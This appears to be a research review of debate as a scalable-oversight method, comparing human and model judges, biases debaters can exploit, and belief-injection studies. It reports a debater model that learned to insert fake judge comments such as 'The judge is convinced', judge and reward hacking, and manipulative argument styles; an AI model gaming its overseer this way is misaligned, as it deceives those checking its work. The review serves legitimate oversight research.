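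Ranking the judges by final accuracy instead of by gain reverses much of the order. People gained the most but finished eighth of the nine kinds of judge, ahead of only Gemma. Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate judge of these 100 claims, with or without a debate. But its accuracy came mostly from what it already knew, and it would not have that knowledge on a question beyond its abilities, where debate is supposed to be useful. The gain is closer to what debate researchers want to measure, but it is comparable only between judges who start with similar accuracy.

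Carro and colleagues recognise much of this. They suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and that their models had probably seen the relevant facts in training. They use this to explain why their model judges gained so little, while the model judges in Khan and colleagues' study, which could not have known the answers, gained a lot.

### Were the judges weaker?

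GPT-5.2 may not count as a weaker model. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* entry lists a combined score of 155 from many tests, compared with 152 for the model Anthropic released on the same day as Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting scored 50 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 49. By these scores, the only model that gained significantly without an injected belief was about as capable as the debaters.

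This partly supports the claim in the paper's title, since no clearly weaker model gained significantly in these tests. It also suggests another explanation, that a judge needs to be capable enough to use the arguments. The results for people don't fully fit either explanation, because people benefited even though Carro and colleagues presume that the gap between judge and debater was widest for them. They call their interpretation tentative because they did not vary the gap directly, and people differ from models in more than capability.

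### Models told what to believe

The researchers injected general beliefs to bring the models' starting accuracy down to about half. They told each model that it was a judge with a particular belief and should "respond authentically from this perspective". The belief was true in half of the runs and false in the rest.

| Judge | Told a true belief | Told a false belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
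| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 95.0% | 17.7% → 26.8% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o improved significantly, by an average of 10 points (p < .001) and 7 points (p = .022) respectively. People gained a similar 10 points across the three groups, but the two models' final accuracy was slightly higher. Both models were older and generally weaker than the debaters, so these results contradict the paper's title if an injected belief is a fair substitute for a real one.

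There is good reason to doubt that models with assigned beliefs are a fair substitute for human judges. The models applied their assigned beliefs more rigidly than people applied their own. Before the debate, the models' specific answers matched their assigned general beliefs 87 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for people and their own beliefs. A person can believe that nobody has achieved controlled fusion and still guess correctly about a particular reactor.

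GPT-5.2's results look more like instruction-following than real belief. Without an assigned belief, it made the best use of the debates of any model that changed significantly, but when assigned a false belief, it abandoned most of its right answers. Each debater's arguments followed from one of the general statements, so the debate made it clearer which specific answer went with which belief. This may have helped GPT-5.2 follow its instructions. After reading the debate, it gave the answer that fitted its assigned belief 97 per cent of the time, up from 85 per cent.

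The judge's instructions were also hard to reconcile. Before the final verdict, the researchers told the judge to take its belief into account and not to rely on general knowledge, but let it change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the mixed results may partly reflect how each model balanced these demands.

It is also hard to interpret what happens when a model gives up an injected belief. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply a language model believes false facts that researchers give it. They tested an open model from Meta on 24 false facts, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. When they stated the facts in the instructions, the model used them in related tasks but often dropped them when a second model argued against them for four turns. Its internal activity also suggested that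 it still represented the statements as false. Gemini 2.5 Pro may likewise have returned to what it had represented as true all along, which is different from a person learning that a sincere belief was wrong.

Slocum and colleagues had more success with training. They wrote tens of thousands of artificial documents that treated a false claim as true, then trained the model on them. The resulting beliefs usually survived argument, except those that contradicted basic knowledge. Neither study used models trained this way as debate judges, but such models would be a better match for people with firm false beliefs.

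Carro and colleagues also tried to change the beliefs of the open models from the inside. A method they call persona capping adjusts a model's internal activity at several layers according to

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0).

Here h is the activity at one layer, v is a direction associated with a persona, and τ is a threshold. When the activity in that direction falls below τ, the adjustment raises it to τ. The personas included a physicist for true beliefs and someone afraid of flying for false ones. With this method alone, answers matched the intended belief only 58 per cent of the time. Combining it with instructions and a demographic profile raised this to 79 per cent.

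Debate did not significantly improve the accuracy of any open model under any of these methods. Qwen did worst, with accuracy falling from 30.7 per cent before the debate to 4.1 per cent after it when all three methods were combined and the intended belief was false. Persona capping made Gemma less accurate before the debate even when the intended belief was true, so the method can damage a model's knowledge as well as change its beliefs.

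People who were more confident after a debate were more often right. In the sample the researchers used to test this, accuracy was 61.3 per cent overall and 75 per cent among judgments with a confidence of at least 85, though only about a quarter of judgments were that confident. In the model panels, judges were 10 points more confident when their verdict fit their assigned belief, but only 3.5 points more confident when it was correct. A supervisor who trusted only these models' most confident verdicts would often have selected for verdicts that fit the assigned belief.

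### Voting and discussion

To study voting among people, Carro and colleagues used existing responses to form 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1 per cent of groups before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence gave 45.8 and 65.3 per cent, two more correct groups each time. The 65.3 per cent was the highest final accuracy in the human experiments. The gain after debate was significant for both kinds of vote (p = .028).

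The gain of 19 points overstates how much voting helped. The individuals in Carro and colleagues' groups gained 13 points, and voting added only a few points to the final accuracy of people judging alone. Condorcet's theorem explains how voting can enlarge a gain. If debate raises the accuracy of independent judges from 45 to 60 per cent, a gain of 15 points, the accuracy of a three-person majority rises from 43 to 65 per cent, a gain of 22 points. The gain is larger partly because voting lowers the starting figure.

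Khan and colleagues' combined human verdicts were right at least 95 per cent of the time, but their judges were individually far more accurate than the judges in the 2026 comparison. They had also read different transcripts of each debate. In the 2026 comparison, all three members of a group read the same transcript, so an honest debater's omission could mislead the whole group.

Discussion did not significantly improve people's accuracy. When small groups discussed the debate for 3 to 10 minutes with a neutral coordinator, their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent, while their average confidence rose by 5 points. In another condition, one person exchanged short messages with two model judges, one given a true belief and the other a false one. People's accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, but the change was not significant.

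The model judges in that condition are another exception to the title. Before any discussion, debate raised the accuracy of those told a true belief from 83.7 to 98.8 per cent (p = .041) and of those told a false one from 22.1 to 32.6 per cent (not significant). On average they gained almost 13 points, compared with 3.8 for the people they then joined. The models lost most of this gain during the discussion.

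The researchers also built panels of three or seven model judges, in which judges with true beliefs outnumbered those with false beliefs by one, or the reverse. On panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, neither kind of voting significantly improved accuracy. Discussion led judges to conform to the majority. Judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1 per cent of the time, compared with 8.2 per cent for those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 53.8 and 5.1 per cent.

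Requiring agreement lowered the panels' accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent (p = .022). The scoring may explain much of this, because the researchers counted panels that failed to agree as wrong, and 4.1 per cent did fail. Carro and colleagues also report that judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, and suggest that incorrect views may be more persuasive. That difference was not significant in the three-judge panels after correction. The judges with false beliefs may also have followed their instructions more rigidly.

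Discussion helped panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, each with its own demographic profile. Their accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent (p = .006), while that of panels of seven identical models fell slightly. However, the mixed panels had been right 61.3 per cent of the time before the debate, so debate and discussion together added only 3 points. The researchers changed the models and the profiles at the same time, so they can't tell which helped. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* reports that discussion can instead make groups of models with different abilities less accurate, even when the stronger models outnumber the weaker ones, because models often give up right answers to agree with the others.

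Research on model panels outside debate helps explain why more judges add so little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring it above 2.6. On the same measure, human annotators were worth 5.8 votes, although this comparison favours people because the majority of human annotators defined the right answer. *SLMJury* (2026) found a similar limit with small models that checked whether answers were correct. The best panel of three scored 89.61 per cent and the best single judge 89.55.

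### The conclusion about automated oversight

Carro and colleagues conclude that their findings support debate for human oversight but "caution against assuming its benefits extend to AI supervisors", especially where high-stakes oversight is fully automated. The data support that caution, because two judges given similar debates could move in opposite directions. A developer who tested only GPT-5.2 would have had no warning about Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemma. The dependence on argument order and the conformity in uniform panels are also reasons not to leave such a system unsupervised.

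The title overstates the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o corrected their judgments when they started near half accuracy, if their injected beliefs count, and the other commercial models had little to correct. The large number of model decisions does not settle the matter, because they all concern the same 100 claims. Debate can also help a weak model. In the 2026 training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, extra turns of debate helped a deliberately weakened judge more than a normal one.

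Debate also left people far from reliable as supervisors. They improved by about 10 points on short factual questions but were still wrong about four times in ten. Rahman and colleagues' persona judges were more accurate than people after debate, but they may already have known the claims, so the result doesn't show that models are better at supervising work beyond their knowledge.

A fairer comparison would use questions that neither the people nor the model judges can answer in advance. Researchers could ask about events that happened after the model judges' training ended, and use newer models trained on those events as debaters. Both kinds of judge would then start near 50% accuracy without anyone telling the models what to believe. This would test how judges use new information, but it would reintroduce an information gap between debaters and judges. To study a gap in reasoning, researchers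 would need problems that are hard for both kinds of judge, and to match the judges' starting accuracy on each problem.

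## Experiments on the biases of human judges

Of two judges who are each right 80 per cent of the time, one may make scattered mistakes while the other makes the same mistake whenever a certain kind of argument comes up. A debater can learn to exploit the repeated mistake but not the scattered ones. Most debate experiments report accuracy, which doesn't distinguish the two kinds of mistake. In 2025 and 2026, two teams returned to human judges to study repeated mistakes directly.

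### Random and shared errors

Majority voting reduces random errors but does not correct errors that all the judges share. If five judges each have an independent 20 per cent chance of getting any question wrong, the majority is right 94 per cent of the time. If instead they all hold the same false belief, which makes them get the same fifth of the questions wrong and does not affect the rest, each judge is still right 80 per cent of the time. The majority is then also right 80 per cent of the time, however many judges vote.

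Real errors are usually a mixture. In the last column below, each judge is right 90 per cent of the time on four fifths of the questions and, because of a shared bias, only 40 per cent of the time on the rest.

| Judges voting | Random errors only | Fully shared errors | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 94% | 80% | 86% |
| 25 | Over 99.9% | 80% | 83% |

In the mixed case, five judges do better than one because voting removes their individual mistakes on the ordinary questions. Twenty-five judges do worse than five because adding voters makes the shared bias more likely to determine the majority answer on the remaining fifth.

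Geoffrey Irving's post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* makes the same distinction between noise and systematic error. A procedure can correct for noise by putting the same question to people enough times. If people are systematically wrong about a question, the procedure has to reach the answer through other questions.

Training makes errors that judges share more harmful, because an argument that exploits a common bias can keep earning rewards, while one that won because a single judge was tired probably won't win again. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI systems do safety research, optimisation removes the mistakes that human reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are mostly the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

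### Detective stories with a known culprit

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) tested whether a debater could win votes through style. The experiment used four short detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, chosen because many readers of the story had thought that person guilty. Each side described the case, made its accusation and then rebutted the other's. The debaters had to keep to the facts of the story, and the judges read only the debate.

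The researchers generated one plain debate for each story. They then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal in a style meant to exploit one of four biases:

- anchoring, or giving too much weight to what one hears first
- verbosity, or taking length for quality
- fallacy oversight, or failing to notice bad reasoning
- a preference for jargon, or taking technical language for expertise.

Each style appeared in two versions on both the culprit's side and the innocent suspect's side. Including the plain debates, there were 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates. Each style supported the right answer as often as the wrong one, so the researchers could separate the effect of style from the effect of truth.

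The researchers recruited 400 people through Prolific and kept 369, after removing those who read implausibly fast or couldn't say what the story was about. Each person judged one debate and earned a small bonus if they named the culprit. Seventy-two read a plain debate and 297 read a manipulated one.

The first speaker won 66.9 per cent of the votes when it used a manipulative style and 49.7 per cent when its opponent did. The estimated effect of a manipulation is half the difference:

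Δ = ½ (0.669 − 0.497) = 0.086,

or 8.6 percentage points (p = .002), with a 95 per cent interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the separate biases ran from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant alone, since only 72 to 76 people saw each one. The verbose versions also included an extra relevant reason, so some of their effect may have been a sensible response to more evidence.

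The following figures come from the published percentages and counts.

| Debates | Judges | Chose the culprit | Chose the manipulative side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72 | 51% | – |
| Manipulated | 297 | 52% | 59% |
| Manipulated, manipulative side speaking first | 148 | – | 67% |
| Manipulated, manipulative side speaking second | 149 | – | 50% |
| All, culprit's accuser speaking first | 179 | 63% | – |
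| All, culprit's accuser speaking second | 190 | 41% | – |

Manipulation did not lower overall accuracy, because it helped the right side as often as the wrong one. The balance could be different in training, since a debater with the wrong answer has less evidence and more reason to rely on style.

Even in the plain debates, the judges were no more accurate than if they had guessed between the two names, whereas people judging debates about stories hidden from them in Khan and colleagues' study were right 88 per cent of the time. The detective stories were chosen to have a tempting wrong suspect, and the debates may not have made the deciding clue clear. Style may sway people more when the evidence leaves them undecided, so the 8.6-point effect might be smaller in debates where the truth is easier to see.

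The plain debates give another reason to doubt that estimate. The first speaker won 70.8 per cent of the votes in plain debates, slightly more than when it used a manipulative style. Compared with plain debates, manipulation helped the second speaker by about 21 points but did not help the first. Only 72 judges voted on plain debates, so this difference could be partly due to chance.

Liu and colleagues also report that people favoured whoever spoke first. They say they balanced the speaking order, but each story always had the same order. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two of the four stories, and people may have seemed to favour the first speaker only because those two stories were easier. Researchers would need to run each story in both orders to separate the two explanations.

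The detective study's most important limit as a test of debate is that the opponent could not react. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged, so no debater told the judge that the other side was padding its case or hiding behind jargon. In 2019, Irving and Askell described a hopeful case in which people correct for a bias once a debater points it out. The detective study shows that people have biases a debater can use, but it doesn't test whether an opponent can undo the effect by pointing them out.

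### What did not protect the judges

After giving their verdicts, the judges answered questions about bias. Of those who had read a manipulated debate, 55 per cent said they had noticed bias, compared with 49 per cent of those who had read a plain debate. Only 30 per cent identified the manipulative side, and 11 per cent identified the type of bias.

Judges who correctly identified the biased side had voted for it less often than the others, 48 per cent of the time compared with 63 per cent (p = .014). Recognising the manipulation may have helped them resist it. But they were asked which side was biased after giving their verdict, so some may have rejected a side for other reasons and then called it biased. They were also no more accurate at finding the culprit (52 per cent compared with 51), since distrusting a manipulative debater only helps when that debater is wrong.

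Judges who had previously judged or taken part in debates were not reliably more accurate than those who had not, and judges familiar with the bias being tested followed it just as often as the others. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since the most confident judges were right less than half the time. It was a much better guide in Khan and colleagues' study, where the judges had practised for weeks and could see which quotations were genuine.

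Two researchers classified the reasoning of the 242 judges who gave usable explanations of their verdicts. Judges who relied on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the others. Almost all of this advantage came from the necklace story, in which 29 of the 34 judges who used physical evidence identified the culprit, compared with 4 of the 16 others. In the story about the football player, judges who used physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest.

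No common style of reasoning protected people from the manipulation. People sided with the manipulative debater 69 per cent of the time when they relied on physical evidence, 67 per cent when they asked who had the opportunity to commit the crime, and 62 per cent when they considered how the suspects behaved. Looking for contradictions may have protected people, since only 2 of the 8 who did so sided with the manipulative debater. But eight people are too few to establish this, and all eight had judged the same story, which was also the one judges found easiest.

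### The models that screened the debates

Six language models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, judged every debate before people did. The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one model's verdict towards the manipulative side and moved none away, and otherwise rewrote it. They had also planned to test whether people and models differ as judges, but dropped this analysis as less central, noting that the debates selected using the models had shifted people in the same direction.

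The researchers did publish the models' verdicts, which allow a rough comparison. In the manipulated debates, the models sided with the manipulative debater in 289 of 384 verdicts, or 75 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for people. The formula above gives a shift of 25 points for the models, about three times the human figure. However, the researchers had selected debates that worked on these models, so the difference doesn't show that people are harder to manipulate.

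An experiment with model judges could therefore have shown that style affects verdicts, and in a sense one did, but it could not have measured how much style affects people's verdicts. It would also have missed any style that affects people's verdicts but not those of any of the six models, because the screening would have discarded it.

The plain debates allow a comparison without this selection. People chose the first speaker 71 per cent of the time, while the models did so in 9 of 24 verdicts, or 38 per cent. Four debates are too few to show much about speaking order in general. But people and models leaned in opposite directions on the same texts, and someone who tested only the models would have predicted the wrong winner overall.

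### Trusting an AI that is usually right

The judges in the detective study did not know which suspect the AI thought guilty. In practice, a supervisor will often know or be able to guess an AI's answer, and will have reason to think that the AI is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people in this position in *Confirmation bias*, named for the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. They told participants that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", then gave them different kinds of help in checking it.

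Recchia and colleagues started from a 2022 experiment in which people who consulted a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. They reanalysed its data on factual questions and found that people were less likely to be right if they had talked to the model for more than one turn. Much of the original success might have come from people answering the questions they knew and trusting the model on the rest. That strategy takes no skill at judging arguments, and it helps less as models come to know nearly everything people know.

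The first study used questions that few people could answer, about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each of 192 participants answered four questions with two options each. GPT-3.5 had answered three of the four correctly when asked directly beforehand. Participants made a first guess, talked freely with GPT-3.5 and then answered again. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation, as in a debate with one speech per side.

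Participants' accuracy rose from about 55 per cent to 71 per cent, but this was significantly below the 75 per cent they would have scored by always accepting the model's original answer (p = .007). People who had read both arguments scored 73 per cent and the others 69 per cent, and the study found no significant benefit overall from showing the arguments.

The reason lies in how often people doubted the model. If a model is right 75 per cent of the time, and a person is right with frequency r when the model is right and w when it is wrong, then

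accuracy = 0.75r + 0.25w.

To be right more often than someone who always trusts the model, a person must catch the model's errors at more than three times the rate at which they reject its right answers. The published counts imply that participants were right about 82 per cent of the time when the model's original answer was right, and 38 per cent when it was wrong. Since they rejected about 18 per cent of its right answers, they would have needed to catch more than about 54 per cent of its errors.

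Participants gave the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong (38 per cent), and even that figure overstates their skill as judges. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants had caught the model contradicting itself, had pieced the answer together from several questions, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions may fail against a model that is consistently wrong or deceives competently.

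Reading both arguments did help when the model was wrong (p < .001), although the researchers had not planned this comparison. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues had found a similar benefit with model judges, which caught far more of an AI's mistakes when a second debater argued against it. The model judges also became somewhat less accurate when the AI was right, but Recchia and colleagues did not find this drop in people.

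### Research that increased misplaced confidence

The second study gave people much more time. The 106 participants were freelancers who were paid at least 840 dollars each to answer 48 questions on the same subjects over several weeks. For every question, they read an answer by GPT-4, which was again right 75 per cent of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online without other AI tools. About half of the participants also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4.

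The list did not help. People who received it were right 73 per cent of the time, and the others 74 per cent (p = .19). In the first wave of participants, the list made people slightly less accurate. In the second wave, when participants could earn 15 dollars for each right answer, it made no difference. The quality of the list was part of the problem, since experts thought only about 40 per cent of the suggested points would be useful to a non-expert.

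After their research, participants were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people who found support for any of the AI's claims trusted its conclusion more as a result. Some increase in confidence would be reasonable, because most of the AI's answers were right and even a wrong answer would contain many claims that research would support. Participants also moved less towards the AI's answer when it was wrong, so their research helped them somewhat to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But when the answer was wrong, about 20 minutes of research left them further from the truth than reading the answer alone.

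Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73 per cent, about the same as the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, and two of them scored higher than any of the 106. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but these results give no sign that the AI's answers made people more accurate.

As of July 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges in which an oversight method worked better than having the judges hear a leading model argue for the answer it preferred. They recommend testing debate with judges who already know which answer the AI favours. A model could play the judge in such a test, and some models show confirmation bias too. But the outcome depends on how much the judge trusts an AI that is said to be usually right, and a model may trust it more or less than a person would.

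### Errors in unknown places

If people have shared errors, a debate could be designed to tolerate them. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, the debater attacking a claim, called Bob, may overwrite a small share of the human answers. Bob names a rule R that picks out the questions people supposedly get wrong, subject to the limit

Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε,

where x is a question drawn at random from some agreed collection and ε is the largest share of errors people are assumed to make.

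The rule would be far too long to write down, so the post proposes freezing a copy of Bob at the start, called Cliff, and asking Cliff about each question as it arises. Cliff returns to the same frozen state every time, so Bob can't change the rule to suit the argument. The organisers can test Cliff on random questions to check that it doesn't reject too many.

A reader made the serious objection that the questions bearing on any one dispute are a tiny share of all questions, so Bob might use his whole allowance on them and defeat a true claim. Another question was how to measure ε when nobody has the right answers. The respondent suggested comparing ordinary verdicts with those of larger, more expert teams that take more time. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until debate stops being useful for the task and then lower it a little, though the respondent admitted that this "isn't amazing".

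Experiments with model judges can't measure ε, because ε describes how often people are wrong. They could help show which questions trained debaters steer towards. But debaters trained against a model would look for that model's weaknesses, and might steer human judges towards questions on which people make more errors or fewer.

### Diverse juries

*Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, a June 2026 paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata, considers debates that divide a claim into smaller ones. Judge hacking means exploiting a judge's biases, and is the human counterpart of the reward hacking seen with model judges. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper shows that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce the risk, and calls urgently for solutions.

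Diversity matters because adding judges can strengthen a shared bias. In the detective study, individual judges sided with the manipulative debater 59 per cent of the time. If each judge had that same chance of siding with the manipulator in every debate and voted independently, the majority of a five-person panel would do so 66 per cent of the time, and the majority of a 25-person panel about 81 per cent.

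If three judges are each wrong on a different fifth of the questions, at most one of them is wrong on any question, so the majority is always right. Real juries will fall well short of this. Judges from different backgrounds may disagree about politics or vaccines and still all prefer a longer speech. The detective study recruited people living in 35 countries, and the manipulations still worked on average, although the study doesn't show whether the same debates misled people from different places.

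Carro and colleagues found that weighted voting gave human juries their highest accuracy, but that voting did not significantly help juries of models. *SLMJury* also found almost no gain from voting, and attributes this to the best model judges making mostly the same mistakes. Choosing judges that make different mistakes might help, but nobody can tell which questions each judge gets wrong when the answers are unknown. Experiments with models can show how shared mistakes limit a jury, but they may underestimate how much voting helps people. Researchers have to test people to find out which errors people share, and which kinds of people don't share them.

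An AI's advice may also make a human jury less diverse. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, the scores of people who saw only the AI's answers had a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, compared with 12 among the ten people who worked without AI. The first figure would have been about 6 if each person had an independent 74 per cent chance of answering each question correctly. Some of the wider spread among people without AI must reflect differences in skill, but the narrow spread is what one would expect if people made the same mistakes because they followed the same AI.

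## Arguments over whether a model can stand in for a human judge

Researchers disagree about how much they can learn about people from debates with model judges. Some think experiments with model judges answer much of the question Irving and Askell asked in 2019, since debate should work with any judge who meets modest requirements. Others reply that the question was about human reasoning, which a model does not share. A newer argument is that human judges matter less than they did, because models will do most of the supervising. Google DeepMind's debate team moved towards this view between 2024 and 2026.

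### The case for model judges

In theory, a debate judge has very little to do. If skilled debaters can reduce every dispute to a step as simple as the last one in the prime-counting game, a small language model can check that step as well as a person can, and researchers lose nothing by using the model. Kenton gave a related reason in an interview with Quanta Magazine, where he said he expected debate to beat simpler methods on most tasks because the judge "gets to see both sides of the argument", which is equally true of people and models.

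Irving and Askell thought that comparisons between debate formats would generalize to new conditions better than raw accuracy would. In both Khan and colleagues' study of hidden stories and Rahman and colleagues' study of Covid claims, people and models judged more accurately with debate than with consultancy. A researcher choosing between two formats may only need to know which is more accurate, and could confirm the result in a small trial with people.

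Researchers can't study some questions without model judges. Kenton and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the theory guarantees accurate verdicts only once the debaters have finished training against the judge, and that this training requires more verdicts than people could give. Researchers also have more control with model judges. They can show a model the same debate twice with one sentence changed, whereas a person would remember the first version.

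These arguments are weaker when the last step of a debate requires interpretation. As Liu and colleagues observe, exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one, and the model judge in the 2024 logic debates often did not. People and models may differ over whether a line in a story was a joke, or whether a medical study was large enough to trust.

Matching rankings are also modest evidence. Two formats can be ranked in only two ways, so a judge with nothing in common with people would match the human ranking about half the time. The result can depend on which model is used, too. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate helped GPT-5.2 but not Claude Sonnet 4.

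### The case that models sidestep the question

Irving and Askell's seven questions, such as whether training improves a person's judgment, were about people, so measuring a model's accuracy answers none of them directly. Recchia and colleagues argue that debate can succeed only if true arguments have a systematic advantage in persuading the judge, and that human biases make it uncertain whether they do. They add that these biases have been studied widely in other work on people and computers, but rarely in scalable oversight. Experiments with a model judge can't resolve this uncertainty unless the model has the same biases as people, and Liu and colleagues note that models share only some of them.

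Training can expose strange weaknesses in a model judge. In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the model trained without a critic learned to add comments to its solutions as if the judge or a critic had written them, such as "The judge is convinced". With the normal judge, almost every solution contained some impersonation by 60 per cent of the way through training. A person checking the mathematics would probably have found this suspicious.

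Research on persuasion gives some measure of how model and human judges differ. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) collected 3,016 pairs of replies from an online forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and mark any reply that changes their view. One reply in each pair had changed the poster's view and the other had not. Eight models played the poster and decided whether each reply would have changed their view.

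The researchers measured agreement with the real posters by Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e),

where p is how often the two agree and e is how often they would agree by chance. Half of the replies had succeeded, so e is 0.5 however often a model accepts a reply. The best model, GPT-5.5, had a kappa of 0.178, which means that it agreed with the posters 59 per cent of the time. The worst, GPT-4o mini, had a kappa of 0.079, or 54 per cent agreement. The models agreed with one another considerably more than with people, although some were much easier to persuade than others. The published error rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80 per cent of the replies and GLM-4.7 about 33 per cent.

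Longer replies and replies with links did better with both people and models. People also responded well to new material and confident language. Replies that stayed close to the original post's wording did better with models, and emotional appeals had less effect on models than on people.

The low agreement probably overstates the problem for debate. Each model had to predict a stranger's response from a single post, and another person might have done little better. Some posters may have left a reply unmarked because they never read it. The subject matter doesn't explain the low agreement, however. Most posts were about values or policy, where there may be no correct answer, but agreement was no better on factual claims.

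In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss a claim with GPT-5 and report their belief after each of its messages. About half barely changed their belief, while the rest shifted substantially early on and then moved part of the way back. Models instructed to act as the participant did not reproduce this behaviour. They scored about 64 out of 100 for resemblance to people, compared with 80 for real participants.

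A simulator that tracked several linked beliefs and updated them after each message scored 81, so better imitation may be possible, though the scores came from another model, GPT-5.4. Moore and colleagues also found that the choice of simulator changed which AI persuaders ranked highest. A researcher who selected debaters by their success with a simulated judge could therefore select different ones depending on the simulator.

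One argument for model judges is that a debate judge needs to reach the right verdict but does not need to reason like a person. If people and a model are each right 95 per cent of the time, they must agree in at least 90 per cent of debates, however differently they reason. As debate makes both more accurate, the choice between them matters less in ordinary debates. It still matters in training, where debaters learn to exploit the judge's remaining errors.

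Another reply is that the people who judge debates in experiments are often stand-ins too. Many participants in recent studies were online workers who spent a few minutes on an unfamiliar subject, whereas a developer might employ experts, train them for months and let them consult one another. An online worker may be no closer to such a judge than a good language model is. Researchers can reduce this problem by training their human judges or recruiting experienced ones, as Michael and colleagues did with university debaters.

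### Four tests of a stand-in

How closely a model must resemble people depends on what researchers want to learn from it.

| What must match | How to test it | What a match would help with |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of protocols | Compare the order in which debate, consultancy and judging alone finish | Choosing a protocol |
| Size of the effects | Compare the gains in accuracy | Deciding whether debate is worth its cost |
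| Particular mistakes | Compare verdicts on the same transcripts | Finding which arguments mislead people |
| Behaviour after training | Train debaters against the model, then show their debates to people | Predicting how people would judge trained debaters |

A model can match the human ranking and still get the size of the effects wrong. GPT-4-Turbo did this in the 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, where it gained much less from consultancy than people did.

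Debate can also improve people's and a model's accuracy by the same amount while leaving them wrong about different questions. Suppose each answers 60 of 100 questions correctly alone and 80 after a debate. The 20 questions they still get wrong could be the same or entirely different. If their errors were independent, they would share about four, so a useful stand-in should share many more than that. Higher accuracy doesn't solve this problem, as Rahman and colleagues found with their persona judges.

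A model could make exactly the same mistakes as people on a thousand transcripts and still differ from them after the debaters are trained, because training produces arguments that the transcripts don't contain. If the new arguments fool the model but not people, the experiment makes debate look worse than it would be with human judges. Debate can also look safer than it is if people have a weakness that the model lacks, since the debaters may never discover it.

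A full test would train one set of debaters with human judges and another with a model judge, then compare what each set learned. Training with human judges is expensive. Some researchers have done the cheaper half of the test by optimising an AI system against a model and then showing its output to people.

### From persuading models to persuading people

*Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2019) is an early example of using a model as the judge. Its "evidence agents" were programs that had to support an assigned answer, right or wrong, by quoting from a passage. The judge was BERT, an early language model that could answer multiple-choice questions. Some agents tried every sentence on the judge and chose the one that most increased its confidence in their answer. Others used a second model trained to predict the judge's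 response.

Perez and colleagues then showed people the question, the possible answers and one chosen sentence. They used 100 questions from each of two reading tests for learners of English. RACE has written passages and four answers per question, and DREAM has conversations and three answers per question. The table shows how often people picked the answer the sentence was meant to support.

| Source of the sentence | RACE | DREAM |
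|---|---|---|
| No sentence | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| People | 41.6% | 50.7% |
| Search using the judge | 38.4% | 50.5% |
| Prediction of the judge's response | 42.0% | 50.0% |

Sentences that persuaded the model persuaded people about as well as sentences chosen by other people did. The agents were much more successful when they defended right answers. On RACE, people accepted the answer the predicting agent defended 74.6 per cent of the time when it was right and 31.1 per cent when it was wrong.

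On RACE, evidence found by searching with the judge itself was less persuasive to people than evidence chosen by predicting the judge's response. Perez and colleagues suggest that the search sometimes found a sentence that affected the judge for no good reason and meant little to people. The predicting model may have missed such sentences because their effect was hard to predict. If so, stronger optimisation against the judge model made the evidence less persuasive to people. The effect did not appear on DREAM, which had much less data for training the predicting model.

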